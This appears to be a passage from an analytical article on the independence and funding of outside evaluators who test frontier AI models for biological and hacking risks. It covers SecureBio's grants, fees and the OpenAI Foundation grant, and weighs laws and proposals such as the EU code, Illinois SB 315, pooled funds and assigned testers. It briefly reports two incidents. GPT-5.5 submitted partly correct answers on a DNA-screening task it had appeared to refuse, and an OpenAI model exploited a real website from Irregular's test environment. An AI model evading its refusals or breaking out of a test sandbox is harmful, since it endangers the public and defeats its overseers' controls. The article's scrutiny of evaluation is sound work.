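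The fund's support for the Virology Capabilities Test counts in its favour. Developers helped pay for a test on which their own models outperformed virologists, a result that gave regulators a reason to worry. But the developers may not have minded much, since the result was also good publicity for their models' capabilities.

Coefficient Giving also supported SecureBio under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a grant of $4 million over three years, awarded in November 2024. This may be the multi-year grant that Mueller and Donoughe mention. Open Philanthropy also reports awarding $18,550 for SecureBio's public dashboard. The dashboard compares rival companies, so a donor is a more natural sponsor for it than a developer whose model might do badly.

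Public contracts give SecureBio's AI team income that no developer can cut off. SecureBio is part of a consortium that will provide the European Commission with biological tests over three years, including the virology test and new ones made for the Commission. The arrangement is awkward because the Commission will rely on an evaluator that also sells services to the companies the Commission regulates.

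### The OpenAI Foundation's grant

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio's detection team $17.2 million. The team reads all the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, so it could notice an engineered pathogen not on any list of known threats. SecureBio says the grant should cut the wait for a usable result after sampling from fourteen days to three. The team's plans for the money cover one year, and the sum is about five times the $3.43 million that Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* records for the detection programme in February 2025. A team that grows this quickly on one donor's money will badly want that donor to renew the grant.

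The Foundation is a separate organisation from the OpenAI company, but its endowment is a stake of about 25% in the company, and the two boards are nearly identical. The head of the detection team disclosed these ties himself and described the precautions. SecureBio keeps the money in its own account and may spend it only on detection. The detection and AI divisions have separate leaders and budgets, detection staff do not review the AI team's reports before publication, and the grant places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish.

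The AI team's leaders nevertheless knew about the application. When they tested GPT-5.5 in April, the application had been under discussion for months and looked promising, but the Foundation had not yet decided. The AI team published its concerns about the model anyway, and the head of the detection team regards this as the best evidence of the AI team's independence. He thought the most serious concern was the model's tendency to answer requests it had just appeared to refuse.

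SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 largely supports his account. The model at least partly refused in 23 per cent of its attempts at the DNA-screening task, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. The report mentions these partial answers only in its detailed results. Its opening summary called the refusals "relatively robust", though it did warn that rewording a request could weaken a refusal. Ordinary editing could explain the omission. But the head of the detection team had said his real worry was that evaluators would gradually become more generous without being asked, and a slightly mild summary is consistent with that.

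SecureBio also has an incentive to exaggerate. When it announced the grant, it cited its AI team's finding that leading models outscore every expert the team has tested, and used this to argue that the world needs better detection. Alarming test results therefore help the detection team raise money. Developers may prefer reassuring results, but the two pressures won't necessarily cancel out, because they may affect different reports.

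A critic in the online discussion objected that paying evaluators creates a bad incentive, and that SecureBio does not improve matters by admitting it. The head of the detection team had promised to speak out, and if necessary resign, if anyone used the grant to pressure the AI team. The critic replied that someone with fewer scruples would take his place, and argued that a multi-year grant would show more respect for SecureBio's independence.

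In response, the head of the detection team conceded that asking for only one year of funding might have been a mistake. He estimated that refusing money linked to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. Refusing all money linked to AI companies, including donations from Anthropic's employees and probably Coefficient Giving's grants, would have made it extremely hard to raise enough. He thought governments should require tests and set rules on conflicts of interest. He did not expect such rules to forbid a grant like this one.

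His reply is a good defence of the grant, since an early warning system could save many lives and the precautions are substantial. It is a weaker defence of the fees, which he acknowledged create a closer connection than the grant does, because the people who test a developer's models belong to the team that receives its payments. The critic is right that disclosure does not remove the incentive. Readers who know about the fee can be more sceptical, but they cannot know how much more.

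### What a clean record would prove

Evaluators have published findings unfavourable to developers, such as SecureBio's on Sol's weak refusals and Los Alamos's on the imaginary red buttons. Developers therefore do not block every unfavourable finding, but these cases do not show how often they block one.

It is hard for outsiders to tell when an evaluator has lost work because of a report the developer disliked. The developer can hire another firm for the next model, or test that model itself, without cancelling a contract or giving a reason. The evaluator may not be free to complain, because the terms of its contract can be confidential.

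If nobody knew of any suppressed findings, that would be only weak evidence that developers suppress none. Suppose developers suppress an important finding in one test out of ten, and the public learns of one in twenty of those cases. After 40 tests, there would still be an 82 per cent chance that the public had heard of none. If the public learned of half the cases, the chance would fall to 13 per cent. The absence of known cases is therefore reassuring only if evaluators can safely reveal interference, so clauses that protect whistleblowers are useful even when nobody invokes them.

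### Developers need evaluators too

Developers have few firms to choose from, especially for hacking tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with an assessment by Irregular, a month after disclosing that one of its models had exploited a real website from Irregular's test environment. The evidence that Anthropic remained a customer of Irregular is weaker, mainly co-founder Omer Nevo's claim that no customer had left.

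Other firms also test models, including Gray Swan, which attacks leading models before their release to find weaknesses. Gray Swan could not necessarily replace Irregular at short notice, because defeating a model's safeguards takes different skills from building a simulated company network for the model to attack. Semafor quoted Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, as saying that a firm could follow every existing best practice and still feel that it probably needed new ones. His sympathy for another testing firm may reflect the risk of similar accidents at his own.

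Qualified evaluators are scarce, which gives them some bargaining power. An evaluator can ask for more time or insist on publishing its own report, and the developer may not find a replacement before launch. OpenAI has acknowledged that the field needs more qualified organisations with stable funding.

But the scarcity of evaluators gives them only limited power as long as outside testing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is for developers that use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers free to decide when that is. A developer may keep a careless evaluator because it can't find another, yet respond to one whose honest work causes trouble by testing the model itself. Scarcity therefore protects careless evaluators more reliably than honest ones. A law that required outside tests would prevent developers from relying only on their own.

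### What the new rules would change

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to such a requirement. Its chairs describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. Developers that sign it must have independent external evaluators test their models for severe risks, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer is exempt only if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

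The second exemption may let a developer legally skip outside testing because specialists are scarce, for example if only two or three firms can test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses and all are busy. The first exemption relies partly on comparing benchmark scores, which are a poor guide to danger, as CAISI's and SecureBio's different findings on GPT-5.5 show.

Under the code, the developer appoints the evaluator. Access is supposed to be free, but the developer will often still have to pay the virologists. The developer's duty is only to have the test done, so the evaluator's right to publish presumably still depends on the contract. The code would increase demand for specialists' work without making them much more independent of the companies that hire them.

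Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

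The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. According to a summary of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The report also goes to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. A developer could not hide an unfavourable audit from the public entirely, but how much the public learned would depend on how heavily the developer could redact the text.

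These audits will examine whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, which is a different job from testing a model. The framework must cover outside evaluations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. If it promises a biology test by outside experts before every major release, the auditor can check that the test took place, but there is little to check if it promises such tests only where the developer thinks them appropriate. An accountant or a lawyer could do much of this work but would need a specialist to judge whether a virology test was any good.

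That specialist should not be the one who ran the test. If SecureBio assessed the model, another organisation would have to review its work, and few could. It is also unclear whether selling licences to a developer counts as having a financial interest in it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise needed. That may be enough time to train auditors in procedure, but it is not long for producing new experts in pathogens or hacking.

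California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help developers and regulators find qualified firms, and the threat of removal could discourage bad work. But a developer choosing from the list may still prefer the most agreeable auditor. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so an auditor in a dispute with a company cannot rely on it for protection.

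Anthropic has pledged to host outside evaluators permanently, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. This deals more directly with access, because an evaluator who works at the company can see a model months before its launch and notice when a planned test does not happen. Anthropic's proposed limits on what it could remove from evaluators' reports would also be an improvement on a general right to approve the reports.

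The pledge may do less for specialists than for organisations such as METR, which study how a company uses its own AI agents. A virologist needs enough time with a helpful-only model more than a desk in the company's office. Because hosting is voluntary, each company presumably decides whom to invite and for how long. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's assumptions, even if the company doesn't pay them.

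### Pooled money, assigned testers and longer grants

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. Even the smallest contribution would have roughly matched the total the AI Safety Fund had raised.

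Under this plan, no single developer could punish an evaluator by withholding a fee. But developers would still supply the money, and an evaluator they all disliked could suffer if they had any influence over the fund. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want an independent non-profit to run the fund, which would also reduce the risk that rivals break competition law by pooling their money. They also recommend a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

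The AI Safety Fund, cited as the main precedent for a permanent fund, shows how fragile this arrangement can be. The non-profit Meridian Institute originally managed it, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, then took over the fund and now decides how to spend the rest of the money. A permanent fund would need rules about who takes over if its manager closes.

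They would also make assessors who work with a single company rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must. Rotation would limit overly close relationships, but it is difficult in a field with so few firms. A new evaluator has to learn how to get a developer's models to perform at their best, and if it uses different tests, scores are harder to compare across models. Each change also gives more people access to dangerous information.

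A government agency or a non-profit could assign testers without setting up a common fund. The developer would announce that a model was nearly ready, the agency would pick a qualified firm, and the developer would pay a fixed rate. Firms could no longer win work by being lenient. The agency would also have to check a firm's other business, because a developer could still pressure an assigned tester by threatening to cancel its licences.

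Assigning testers takes time, which developers rarely allow, and it works only if the chosen firm has a legal right to test the model. It would also give considerable power to whoever makes the assignments. A government that wants to use a model, or is quarrelling with its developer, might choose a tester likely to reach the result it wants. Publishing a list of qualified firms and choosing at random from those without a conflict of interest would make that harder.

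Longer grants require no new law or institution. An evaluator with three years of funding can withstand losing a customer, whereas one that depends on separate contracts has to worry about the next contract whenever a developer releases a model. But a grant does not provide access to unreleased models, and donors have views that could influence the evaluator. SecureBio's experience also suggests that there may not be enough money from people without ties to the AI industry. A multi-year grant from a developer's foundation would be safer than an annual one, but the evaluator could still feel pressure to please the developer as the grant neared its end.

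Assigning evaluators to developers and giving them a right of access would do the most for independence, because developers could no longer choose who tests them. Pooled funding would help pay for this, and longer grants could keep evaluators in business until governments act. None of these measures guarantees that evaluators may publish their findings, so a law would have to grant that right separately.

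Evaluators could immediately start publishing, each year, the share of their income that comes from each developer and from donors with ties to one. SecureBio already discloses whether a developer paid for a particular assessment. An annual figure would show whether the evaluator could afford to lose that developer's funding, without revealing anything about viruses or unreleased models.
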